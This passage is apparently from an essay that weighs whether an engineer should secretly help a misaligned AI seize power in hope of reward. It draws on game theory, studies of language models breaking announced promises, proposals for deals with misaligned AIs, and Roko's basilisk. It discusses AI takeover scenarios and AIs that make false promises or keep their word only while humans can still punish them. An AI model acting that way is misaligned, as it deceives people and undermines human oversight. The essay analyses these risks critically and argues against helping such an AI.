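The AI that makes the promise may also be unable to bind the AI that has to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI might promise sincerely, but they compare its later self to an adult who feels no obligation to keep promises made at age four. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes a simpler failure in current AI agents, which sometimes promise things they have no means of doing. A weak AI that offers the engineer a fortune after its victory might be promising something it has no means of delivering, on behalf of a later self that won't feel bound by the promise.

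The last step of the argument is that humans couldn't verify an AI's promise. Suppose a laboratory knows that a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's own AI. The laboratory and its AI would both gain from an honest deal. But even if the AI could commit itself to the deal, the laboratory couldn't tell that commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. The AI might offer tools for reading its mind, but people couldn't tell whether the tools worked.

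Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If the buyer can't tell which is which, the purchase is a good bet only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. In the example, most of the salesmen can tell which customers are easy to fool, and they show those customers the broken cars. The buyer therefore can't estimate that chance from the share of working cars in the whole market. The engineer's threshold is only 27%, but an AI might similarly keep its promises to anyone able to detect a false one and cheat everyone else.

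These arguments are about bargains on behalf of humanity, but a single helper asks for far less. Keeping one person comfortable would use a negligible part of what a victorious AI controlled, so even a faint preference for keeping its word might be enough. The helper also has less bargaining power. Humanity could in principle refuse to release any AI whose promises it couldn't verify, but if one engineer refused, the AI could ask someone else. Developers can also study a system's internal workings together, while an engineer acting in secret can't ask colleagues whether an offer looks genuine.

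### FairBot

Promises between advanced agents may sometimes have value. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code and then play a single round.

A program called FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system is reliable, no program can exploit it. A program that instead cooperated only with exact copies of itself would defect against an equivalent program written in another language. If two programs each ran the other to predict its move, neither would ever finish.

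When two FairBots meet, the outcome is not obvious because each needs a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, provides the answer. By this theorem, if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for a statement S, it can also prove S.

If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, because the proof would show that the other cooperates. The proof system can prove this conditional from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

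Some AI systems can already reason about each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read its opponent's, and the best language models scored above 85% on a test of such reasoning. The engineer can't do the equivalent, which would mean working out how the AI makes decisions now and how it will make them after it becomes far more capable. Barasz and colleagues wrote that their results have no direct implications for dealings among humans, who read each other's minds far less reliably than these programs read code.

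They also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. They saw nothing wrong with this, and joked that a person with a cold doesn't infect friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse. An engineer who helps the AI because of a promise that nobody can check is like the program that always cooperates. The AI gets the help whether or not it intends to keep the promise, so the engineer's decision gives it no reason to do so.

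### How human victors have treated their allies

Human victors have both kept and broken such promises. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the European powers that signed treaties with Native American tribes, then drove the tribes off the land once they could no longer resist. The Europeans had no spotless reputation to protect, and may have felt little obligation to foreigners who no longer threatened them. Other European groups mostly kept their agreements, and some of the tribes they made them with still exist.

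Mir Jafar's case is closer to the engineer's because he was an insider who sided with an outside power. He commanded Bengal's forces in the eighteenth century, when Britain's East India Company offered to help him become nawab, or ruler. He got the title, but the Company was soon effectively ruling Bengal. An AI could likewise deliver what it literally promised and leave the engineer with a reward worth 20 units instead of 100.

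Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that many rulers generously rewarded even their foreign supporters, but give no examples. A few examples either way can't show how often victors reward their supporters. Generous rulers usually had rivals to worry about and future supporters to attract, and some had a sense of honour. An AI with no rivals left would lack the first two motives and might lack the third. The broken treaties apply more easily to an AI, because they show that honour may not be enough to make even humans keep a promise when the weaker side can't retaliate.

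### Payment in advance and in instalments

The AI could remove the need for trust by paying a bribe in advance, as in the earlier example. Even if the engineer expected no further reward if the AI won, the bribe would only have to cover the expected penalty, (1 − *p*)*h*, which is 16 units when *p* is 0.6 and 32 when *p* is 0.2.

An advance also creates the opposite risk, because the AI then has to trust the engineer. The engineer could take the money and report the AI, which couldn't go to court to recover it. Paying in instalments limits what either side can lose. If the AI paid 4 units after each of ten small jobs, it would gain only 4 units by skipping a payment, and the engineer could stop work immediately.

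Some of the most valuable help can't be split into small jobs that are each paid for separately. Once the engineer has handed over a password or copied the system's files, the AI has the full benefit. A single small job may also be enough for a conviction, so the engineer could face most of the legal risk after receiving only the first payment. An AI weak enough to need help may also have little money, and investigators could trace a large transfer.

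Money paid beforehand also cannot replace every kind of reward. If the AI offers to spare the engineer from harm or punishment, it can only keep that promise after it has won, so the reward gap in those versions still depends on *t*.

### Can AIs trust human promises?

Some AI safety researchers want to offer deals to misaligned AIs. A developer might offer money or computing time to a system that reveals its real goals or stops hiding its abilities. In these deals the AI usually acts first and has to trust people to deliver the reward.

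An AI has good reasons to doubt a promise of reward. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that developers have a strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment. Developers routinely test how models behave in invented situations, so a genuine offer may look like another test. They also control much of what a model sees, and no law prevents people from defrauding a model.

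Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes a partial solution. A company would reserve a pair of markers for important messages to its models and promise not to lie in the text between them, with a few stated exceptions. It would remove the markers from users' messages so that outsiders couldn't imitate them, log every authorised use and publish a compliance report each quarter. It would also save the models it had deployed, so that it could later compensate any harmed by accepting a false offer.

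Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, have already tried a small deal with an AI. They tested whether Claude 3 Opus would lie less if it could object to tasks it disliked. In one version, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice if it objected. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering it a chance to take its objection to Fish. The experiment shows that people can keep a promise to an AI, but not that payment was what influenced the model.

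Humans are better placed than a victorious AI to make believable promises. A company that pays one model can expect to deal with later ones, which may learn from their training data whether the company kept its word. The company can also publish its rules and let outsiders check that it follows them. The AI's offer to the engineer is private, so outsiders can't check whether the AI honors it. Transformer also raises the question of whether a deal with one running copy of a model would bind the others, and the engineer may have dealt with only one copy.

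These deals could make helping an AI riskier for the human. Researchers want misaligned AIs to provide evidence of their own wrongdoing, and that evidence might include the name of a human accomplice. If this doubled the engineer's chance of conviction to two in five, the penalty gap would rise to 80. The break-even odds would rise from 0.29 to 0.44, even if the AI were certain to reward the engineer after winning.

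### Do language models keep their word?

One reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that language models learn from human writing and may pick up the habit of keeping promises. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason, but they expect that a superintelligence would not. Researchers can at least test whether current models have this habit.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six group games, each played once. In one game, diners split a bill equally, so each can gain by ordering an expensive dish that the others help pay for. The researchers told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its real move in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4%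 of the time when their gain would harm it. But the researchers had written the announcements, so no model was breaking its own promise, and they had instructed each model to maximise its outcome.

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own announcements and played ten rounds in groups of five. How often they broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game where everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made, but it did so 61.9% of the time when someone had to volunteer to bear a cost. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%. Where models broke their word most often, they had usually planned to do so before making the announcement.

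The study also shows that a player who trusts the others can do badly. Llama 4 Maverick tended to act on other players' announcements. When one copy of it joined four copies of Claude in the restaurant game, it averaged 0.02 points a round, while each Claude copy averaged 2.62. The instructions again told the models to maximise their outcomes, and the researchers warn against using their figures as estimates for AI systems in ordinary use.

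Alliances give a model more reasons to keep its word, since a betrayed partner can fight back. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then give secret orders to their armies. The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The four models they tracked were much less reliable when a promise required action. They broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

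These rates probably overstate deliberate betrayal. The researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and models in their tests often gave orders that the rules didn't allow. The researchers also used another language model to identify promises and judge whether players kept them.

Trust games are closer to the engineer's position, because one player gives up points first and the other decides how many to return. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that models showed some trust and reciprocity that strategy alone didn't explain, even when researchers told them to be selfish. But in repeated games, the models repaid trust differently from humans.

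The most relevant results come from games with a known last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 57% of the time in the tenth and final round, compared with 10% to 20% for humans in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. An agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) likewise chose the most selfish profitable move in the last round. When *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* hid the length of the game, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round fifteen.

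The engineer's threshold of 0.27 falls between the final-round rates for Claude and Gemini, but neither rate estimates *t*, because the models had made no promises in the prisoner's dilemma and their opponents were equals. The leading models in Affonso's study also played each combination of game and opponent only once. Some of those opponents were programs that always defected, so Claude might have treated a loyal partner better than the 57% suggests.

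The engineer would also learn little about a future winner by studying its predecessors. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

No experiment has tested an AI that had already taken lasting control. The models tested were playing for points, and their developers could still retrain them or switch them off. If a model breaks its word under those conditions, the engineer has a reason to doubt its offer. Keeping its word is much weaker evidence that it can be trusted, because an AI that meant to cheat its helpers after winning would also have good reason to keep its promises until then.

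## What a victor would gain by rewarding or punishing

The engineer wouldn't need a promise if the AI had its own reasons to treat helpers well. Some people have no promise, because no AI has approached them and they only hope that a future one will favour its early supporters. Either way, the reward depends on whether a victorious AI would gain anything by treating helpers and refusers differently.

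### Victors that treat everyone alike

An AI could win and still leave helpers no better off than refusers. The table uses the engineer's grim payoffs for an AI that rewards helpers and adds three AIs that treat helpers and refusers the same.

| What the victorious AI does | Helper | Refuser | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone | −300 | −300 | 0 |
| Takes what it wants and ignores individuals | −100 | −100 | 0 |
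| Treats everyone well | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Spares its helpers | 0 | −100 | 100 |

The wager therefore fails whether a person expects the AI to be kind or murderous. Someone who expects kindness has a reason to hope the AI wins, but will enjoy the same good life even if they refuse to help it.

Let *v* be the chance that a victorious AI discriminates in favour of its helpers. It affects the engineer's expected gain just as the chance of a kept promise did, so when *p* is 0.6 the gain is 60*v* − 16, which is again positive only if *v* is above about 0.27. To favour its helpers, the AI must know who helped, judge that the help deserves a reward, be able to provide one and have a reason to do so. If each of these four conditions has a 0.7 chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, *v* is 0.7⁴, or 0.24, and helping has an expected loss of 1.6. If each has a 0.8 chance, *v* is 0.41 and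 helping has an expected gain of 8.6.

### Knowing whom to reward, and for what

Some researchers want humans to reward AIs that side with them, which raises the same practical problems with the roles reversed. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a deliberately one-sided proposal, recommends paying these AIs after a period of explosive technological progress. By then, it argues, checking which AIs had really cooperated and paying them generously would take very few resources. A victorious AI might need just as few to search old records for its human helpers.

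But a victorious AI could only search records that still existed, and the engineer has a strong reason to destroy them. Suppose that deleting some logs halves both the engineer's chance of conviction if the AI loses and the chance that the AI recognises the engineer as a helper if it wins. Both gaps then halve, the penalty gap to 20 and the reward gap to 50. The break-even odds therefore stay at 0.29, but the expected gain from helping falls from 44 to 22.

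After an AI victory, many people would claim to have helped. If the AI recognised 90% of real helpers but wrongly rewarded 30% of refusers, the reward gap would be 100 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 60, and the break-even odds would rise to 0.40. Both kinds of mistake reduce what the engineer gains by helping, because that gain is the difference between the expected rewards of helpers and refusers.

An AI that knows exactly what each person did might conclude that most of it made no difference. This is a problem for the wager, which assumes that one person's help doesn't change who wins. Suppose the AI rewards people in proportion to results, and gives 100 units to someone who raised its chance of winning by 0.1. Each of the thousand helpers in the earlier example raised that chance by 0.0008, so each would get 0.8 units. With the engineer's penalty gap, the break-even odds would be 0.98. The wager works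 better with an AI that rewards loyalty whether or not it was useful, but such an AI needs some reason to value loyalty for its own sake.

An AI that controls the world's resources should easily be able to pay a helper who wants money. Sparing someone from a general disaster is harder. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and favours developing it faster, points out that even someone who survived an AI catastrophe in a bunker would lose countless people they knew, the world economy and the freedom to travel. If the engineer valued survival in such a world at −260 and death at −300, the reward gap would be only 40 and the break-even odds would be 0.50.

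### When an AI still needs people

An AI that depended on human work would have a practical reason to treat workers well. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks how far such reasons could restrain a misaligned AI that does not value human welfare. In Thompson's example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc.

At first, people can still punish theft. The AI decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people decide how to respond. Suppose unpunished theft is worth 10 to the AI, buying is worth 1, and punished theft is worth −5. (These and the other numbers used here for Thompson's model are only illustrations.) The AI buys the zinc if it expects theft to be punished, and steals it otherwise. It should expect punishment only if people would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. The AI hasn't won at this stage,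 because people can still enforce their own rules.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that people can move some of their zinc production to a rival AI's territory. The AI can take everything at once, after which people leave and it gets much less. Or it can "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Let *x* be what it gains by taking everything, *y* what it gains in each period by skimming, and *z* what it gains in each later period if people have left. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. Skimming forever is worth

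*y* + *wy* + *w*²*y* + … = *y*/(1 − *w*),

while taking everything first is worth

*x* + *wz*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both by 1 − *w* and rearranging shows that the AI should skim if

*w*(*x* − *z*) ≥ *x* − *y*.

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI could grab today. The left-hand side is the drop in its takings after the grab, from *x* to *z*, multiplied by *w* because the drop comes a period later. If *x* is 10, *y* is 6 and *z* is 2, the AI skims when *w* is at least 0.5. A patient AI with a *w* of 0.9 gets 60 by skimming and 28 by taking everything.

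The same formula applies if there is no rival to flee to. People who have lost everything have little incentive to keep producing, so theft still reduces what the AI can take later. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on dictators and concludes that a patient AI would rule like a "rational autocrat", taxing people instead of ruining them. It might also limit its own powers, for example by fixing a tax rate, to persuade people to produce more.

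In the bleakest version, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. It would take all of any large surplus, so people produce only enough to live on unless the AI pays them in advance for more. Suppose the AI values a trade at 6, leaving people alone at 3 and stealing their few supplies at 1. Because the zinc arrives only after the payment, the trade is worth 6*w*, and the AI pays if *w* is at least 0.5. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they stay poor. Thompson adapted this version from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

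Thompson uses the principle of comparative advantage to argue that an AI far better than humans at everything could still gain by leaving zinc production to them. The AI might make zinc more efficiently than people do, but its computing power might be worth far more when it is designing tiny machines or planning space travel. A surgeon who types quickly may still employ a typist for the same reason.

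This reply is weaker if the AI can easily build robots, because workers need food, land and energy that the AI could put to other uses. Thompson thinks a digital AI would be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but patience protects people only while their work is valuable. In the example with a *w* of 0.9, suppose the AI will need human zinc for only two periods. Skimming then brings in 6 + (0.9 × 6) = 11.4, while taking everything in the first period brings in 10 + (0.9 × 2) = 11.8, so the patient AI takes everything.

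### Helpers or humans in general?

If Thompson is right, people would be better off under the AI than many writers expect, but the results still don't support the wager, because the model treats humanity as a single party. In the model, the AI restrains itself for the sake of what people will produce in future. Someone who can refine zinc is equally useful to it whether they helped or refused, so the reward gap is zero. The engineer would share in the benefits without having helped.

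The engineer's past help also gives no bargaining power of the kind Thompson describes. Workers can stop producing zinc, but the engineer can't take back files that the AI already has. Helpers would benefit only if their past conduct made them more useful later. The AI might, for example, favor people who had already worked for it when appointing human administrators. Suppose the engineer's chance of such a post is one in five after helping and one in ten after refusing, and the post is worth 100 units. The reward gap is then 10 units, and helping breaks even at a *p* of 0.80. At a *p* of 0.6, helping loses 10 units on average.

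Barnett gives another reason to expect trade between unequal parties. People would gladly supply mosquitoes with stored blood if the mosquitoes agreed never to bite anyone. The deal is impossible because mosquitoes can't communicate or make commitments, not because humans are vastly more powerful. Barnett argues that a rational agent gets what it wants in the way that uses the fewest resources, and that supplying blood would use fewer resources than wiping mosquitoes out. An AI might likewise need fewer resources to trade with humans than to kill them.

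But this bargain also concerns future behaviour. If a victorious AI paid people to stop causing trouble, it would pay those who could still cause some, and they are more likely to be its former opponents than its helpers. The reward gap could then be negative, with opponents receiving more than helpers. However, the AI might imprison opponents instead if that were cheaper than paying them.

### Reputation and gratitude

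An AI with no use for the engineer might still care what other powerful agents thought of it. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that agents with power over one another can reach arrangements other than conquest or extermination. If several AIs shared the world, each might want to be known for repaying its allies. LessWrong's article on Roko's basilisk explains that agents that can show they are trustworthy can make deals that others can't.

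An AI might reward the engineer to look trustworthy, but the reward would be poor evidence of trustworthiness, because even an AI planning to betray its major allies could easily keep one person in comfort. Other AIs would learn more from how it had treated partners as strong as itself. They might also dislike seeing it reward a disloyal employee, since they would have subordinates of their own. Reputation also matters only if other powerful agents exist, and their existence makes it less likely that the engineer has backed the eventual winner.

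A victor might reward a helper out of gratitude even if no one else would know. An AI trained on human writing might value repaying favours, and even a weak version of that value could be enough, because rewarding the engineer would take so little of its resources. But people are usually more grateful for help given out of goodwill than in the hope of a reward, and a helper, as defined here, hopes for personal benefit. An AI that had learned gratitude from people might also have learned to disapprove of treachery.

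The AI might also have learned to be kind, and a kind AI would look after people who refused to help it. It could still give its helpers something extra, but someone who already had all the comforts an AI could provide might value a bonus very little. If the bonus were worth 20 units to the engineer, the break-even odds would be 0.67. The wager works best with an AI that is grateful to the few people who helped it and indifferent to everyone else. Such an AI is possible, but few possible AIs would fit that description.

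### Siding with AIs against aliens

The wager seems more attractive when the regime in power is bad. In an online discussion of whether misaligned AIs would cooperate with humans, one commenter imagined living under an oppressive alien species that was building AI. The commenter would probably side with the AIs, expecting a "decent shot" at getting something in return. The aliens would probably fail to reward cooperation even if individual aliens meant well, because in this scenario they coordinate as badly as humans do now.

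The person in the story stands for a present-day AI that must choose between its human makers and later AI systems, so the commenter wasn't recommending that humans help an AI. The commenter thought later AIs would repay their helpers better than humans would. Even if that is true when the helpers are AIs, later AIs may not treat human helpers the same way.

Apart from trust, the alien story is also persuasive because a person living under oppression has less to lose. Suppose life under the aliens is so bad that the engineer would lose only 50 units from a conviction instead of 200. With the same one-in-five chance of conviction, the penalty gap is 10 and the break-even odds are about 0.09. At a *p* of 0.6, this engineer needs a victorious AI to have only a 7% chance of rewarding them, compared with 27% for an engineer with a good salary in a free country.

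Barnett, who hopes that AIs will gain influence peacefully through legal rights and voluntary trade, asked why the commenter's trust should apply only to the alien case. If people can rely on AIs to reward those who help them take power, AIs should also be able to make ordinary bargains with humans. AIs could sell their work, own property and win senior jobs, while humans retired in great wealth and gradually lost influence. A selfish person who expected this could share in the wealth without committing a crime.

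Another participant replied that an AI satisfied with a moderate share of power is hard to tell apart from one that wants to take over, especially early on, when humans could still stop it. The participant compared an AI that wants to take over to a merciless sociopath that never ages and can copy itself. Such an AI might keep its short-term promises while human institutions could still punish it, and make larger promises that it never intended to keep.

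This reply defends the refusal to trust AIs in ordinary trade, but it undermines the trust that a helper needs. Both positions can be held together, because rewarding a few conspirators takes far fewer resources than sharing an economy with eight billion people, so an AI might seize power and still reward them. But an AI that chose conspiracy to save resources would save a little more by withholding the reward. To expect a reward, the engineer must think that the AI would seize power to save resources but would not cheat its helpers for the same reason.

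### Roko's basilisk

The punishment version of the wager also works only if the victor has a motive to punish. In the argument now called Roko's basilisk, the AI punishes people to influence what they did before it existed. Roko's July 2010 post, quoted on LessWrong, was about an AI designed to promote humanity's considered values, not a misaligned one. Roko suggested that this AI might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about threats to human survival but gave less than all their spare income to reducing them. Fear of the punishment would increase donations, making a good outcome more likely. Roko meant this as a reason not to build such an AI.

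For the threat to work, an AI in the future must influence people in the past. LessWrong explains this with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice, who lives first, can leave Bob a large sum of money. Bob is a program that will do things Alice likes if she left the money and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Alice has read Bob's code and is certain that someone will eventually run it, she has a reason to leave the money before Bob runs.

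Whether Bob would punish Alice depends on his decision theory. If he follows causal decision theory, punishing her would waste resources, because it can't change what she has already done. Alice can see this in his code, so she doesn't comply. Roko relied on timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed partly so that agents who understand each other's reasoning could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that follows it considers how its decision is linked to another agent's accurate prediction of that decision, even if the prediction came first. Bob might then punish Alice because being a program that punishes is what makes her comply.

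Yudkowsky's main reply was that an AI that carried out the threat would be spending resources "at no gain to itself". He accepted that an unusual decision theory might overcome this objection, but argued that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out. People would therefore need very detailed knowledge of the AI to be sure it wasn't bluffing, and he thought nobody, himself included, had that knowledge. He also saw no reason to seek it, since understanding the AI that well would only give it a motive to carry out the threat.

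If an AI follows causal decision theory, the main reply to the basilisk applies equally to rewards. According to LessWrong's account, such an agent wouldn't waste resources on "rewarding or punishing a once-off decision" already in the past. The engineer's help would also be in the past, so someone who dismisses the basilisk on this ground can't expect a reward from the same AI, unless it has some further motive such as gratitude or a continuing need for the engineer.

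Under other decision theories, rewards have an advantage over threats. An exchange of help for a reward can benefit both sides, so both want the AI's intentions to be clear. A threat benefits only the side that makes it, and the target does better as someone who never gives in, because threatening such a person is pointless. Yudkowsky recommended accepting mutually beneficial deals and ignoring blackmail, but according to LessWrong, nobody has formally proved that a decision theory can do both. The engineer could adopt this policy, but would still have to understand the AI about as well as FairBot understands its opponent before relying on the reward.

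An AI with a few dozen helpers could also reward all of them easily, while punishing everyone who hadn't helped would mean punishing nearly the whole human race. Punishment would be even less worthwhile if the AI still needed human labour. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would have a selfish reason to avoid gratuitous cruelty, because tortured people produce less. The AI could limit its punishments to people it had asked for help, and the engineer might be one of them. But if 40 of the 100 units in the engineer's reward gap came from the threat of punishment, and the AI had no motive to carry out that threat, the gap would fall to 60 and the break-even odds would rise from 0.29 to 0.40.

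## Very large rewards and very small chances

The doubts about the reward weaken the case for siding with A more when they are combined, because the engineer is rewarded only if A wins, knows who helped it and then treats helpers better than bystanders.

Suppose A has a 0.3 chance of winning. If it wins, it has a 0.5 chance of knowing who helped, and if it knows, a 0.1 chance of rewarding them more than bystanders. The chance of that reward is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.015, or about one in 67. The expected losses are the same as before, 15 from a hostile rival and 16 from the risk of conviction if neither AI wins. A reward of 100 gives an expected gain of 1.5 − 31 = −29.5. To break even, the engineer would need a reward of 31/0.015, or about 2,067 units.

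These probabilities are invented, like the payoffs. They are useful for comparing the doubts, which the table does by removing one at a time.

| Doubt removed | Chance of payment | Expected losses | Gain from a reward of 100 | Reward needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 31 | −29.5 | 2,067 |
| A always knows who helped | 0.03 | 31 | −28 | 1,033 |
| A always pays the helpers it knows about | 0.15 | 31 | −16 | 207 |
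| A has no rival and gets B's chance of winning | 0.03 | 16 | −13 | 533 |

With a reward of 100 units, the rival matters most, because it halves the chance of payment and adds a separate loss. At that reward, removing any single doubt still leaves the engineer worse off for helping. For any reward above 125 units, the doubt about A's willingness to pay matters most, because it cuts the chance of payment to a tenth.

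### A longer life as the reward

An obvious reply is that the reward could be much larger. A victorious AI might be able to stop its helpers from ageing. In an earlier example, an ordinary year of life was worth 5 units to the engineer, so 2,067 units is about 413 extra years, if each year is worth as much as the one before. A thousand extra years would be worth 5,000 units. The engineer would then gain 75 − 31 = 44 units by helping, the same as when there was one possible victor and it always rewarded its helpers.

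This calculation keeps the chance of receiving the reward at 0.015 while the reward grows fiftyfold. But an AI that would give a helper a comfortable retirement might not keep that person alive for a thousand years. If a reward ten times as large is only a tenth as likely, the expected reward stays at 1.5 and helping loses 29.5, however much the AI offers. If the chance falls more slowly, so that a reward a hundred times as large is a tenth as likely, helping breaks even when the reward reaches about 43,000 units.

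Nobody knows how fast the chance falls as the promised reward grows. An AI that controlled the world might find a thousand years of life almost as easy to provide as fifty. But an AI that meant to cheat could promise a million years as easily as one, so a very generous offer may be a sign of a lie.

### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a short way to write enormous numbers. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high, each the exponent of the one below.

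Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that judged claims by a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The longer the computer program needed to describe a claim, the lower the probability the AI would give it. An extra arrow lengthens the program only slightly, so the probability falls only slightly while the number of victims grows enormously, and the AI would have to pay. Yudkowsky would sooner question his "grasp of 'rationality'" than hand over five dollars himself, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the reasoning.

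*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet. Pascal sensibly replies that this larger promise is much less likely to be kept, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

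The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that this is true and that the mugger would use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. This answer loses him the wallet, because he has agreed to a probability that doesn't fall as the promise grows. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. At those odds, the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

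An AI could do the same to the engineer by first asking how likely it is to keep any promise at all, then naming the reward. The engineer should reply that the likelihood depends on the promise.

The main difference from Pascal's third argument is that Bostrom's mugger insists the powers on offer are "strictly finite". An infinite prize works on everyone who gives it any chance at all, but a finite prize fails if the person is sceptical enough, so the mugger has to find out Pascal's probability before naming the prize. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, points out that a single finite prize could still be large enough for everybody. Only finitely many people will ever live, so there is a lowest positive probability that any of them gives to God's existence, and a prize that would persuade the person with that probability would persuade all the others too. A finite prize also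 avoids the difficulties with infinity.

### Infinite prizes and coin tosses

Suppose that endless life has infinite utility and that the engineer tosses a coin, helping A if it lands heads and refusing if it lands tails. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as helping outright. Hájek shows that the same is true of rolling a die, or of wagering for God only if a meteor passes through a mountain by a quantum fluke. It is even true of going for a beer, since a person who does so might still wager for God later. Every act that leaves some chance of the prize has the same infinite expected utility, so Pascal's premises don't imply that anyone must wager for God.

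The AI version has this problem more directly. A refuser might receive endless life from a kind AI that gives it to everyone, or from one that mistakes the refuser for a helper. If endless life has infinite value, even the slightest chance of either makes refusing as good as helping.

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends Pascal against the coin toss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a person whose coin lands tails is back where they started, with the same reason to toss it again, so the coin will eventually land heads and they will wager for God anyway. Robertson replied that the person could instead roll a series of dice with 4 sides, then 9, then 16 and so on, and wager for God only on rolling a one. They would then have only a one-half chance of ever wagering for God, even if they kept rolling forever.

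A simpler remedy is to prefer whichever act gives the best chance of the prize, as anyone would with Duncan's two lottery tickets. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed this as a tie-breaker, but it isn't part of the usual theory of expected utility.

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, builds a theory that does. It gives outcomes no utilities of their own and only compares them with each other. With ordinary payoffs, the utility of X relative to Y, measured from a base point Z that is no better than either, is

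*U*(X, Y; Z) = (*u*(X) − *u*(Z)) / (*u*(Y) − *u*(Z)).

Under the engineer's grim payoffs, a rewarded helper gets 0, a refuser under AI rule gets −100 and a refuser under human rule gets 100. On a scale where the worst of these outcomes is 0 and the best is 1, the helper's life has a utility of 100/200 = 0.5. The engineer would therefore be indifferent between the helper's life and a gamble with an even chance of each of the other two outcomes.

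In Bartha's theory, X is infinitely better than Y if a person would give up Y for any chance of X, however small, even though failure would leave them with Z. If endless life is infinitely better than everything else, it scores 1 relative to itself and every ordinary outcome scores 0. The score of an act is then its chance of bringing endless life. Helping A scores 0.015. If refusing offers no chance of endless life, tossing a coin to decide whether to help scores 0.0075.

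This answers the coin-toss objection to Pascal's argument, but it doesn't always favour helping. Suppose that B, if it wins, has a 0.1 chance of giving endless life to everyone who didn't help A. Refusing then scores 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, twice as much as helping, so the engineer should refuse. The risk of prison doesn't affect the result, because a finite loss makes no difference when the prize is infinite.

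Bartha's theory also shows that the argument requires a person to be willing to give up any ordinary good for the faintest chance of the prize. Bartha admits that such an attachment to the prize might look "fanatical" and that Pascal's argument doesn't work for people who don't feel it. An engineer who wouldn't accept certain imprisonment for a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless life doesn't value endless life infinitely, even if they say they do.

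Another way Hájek deals with the coin toss is to use infinite numbers that get smaller when halved. There is always a larger number of this kind, so he thinks using them would be unfaithful to Pascal, who held that nothing could be better than salvation. Defenders of the AI version aren't bound by Pascal's theology, so they can accept that an AI's reward isn't the best thing imaginable, but they still have to persuade people to value it infinitely.

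### Equally vast losses

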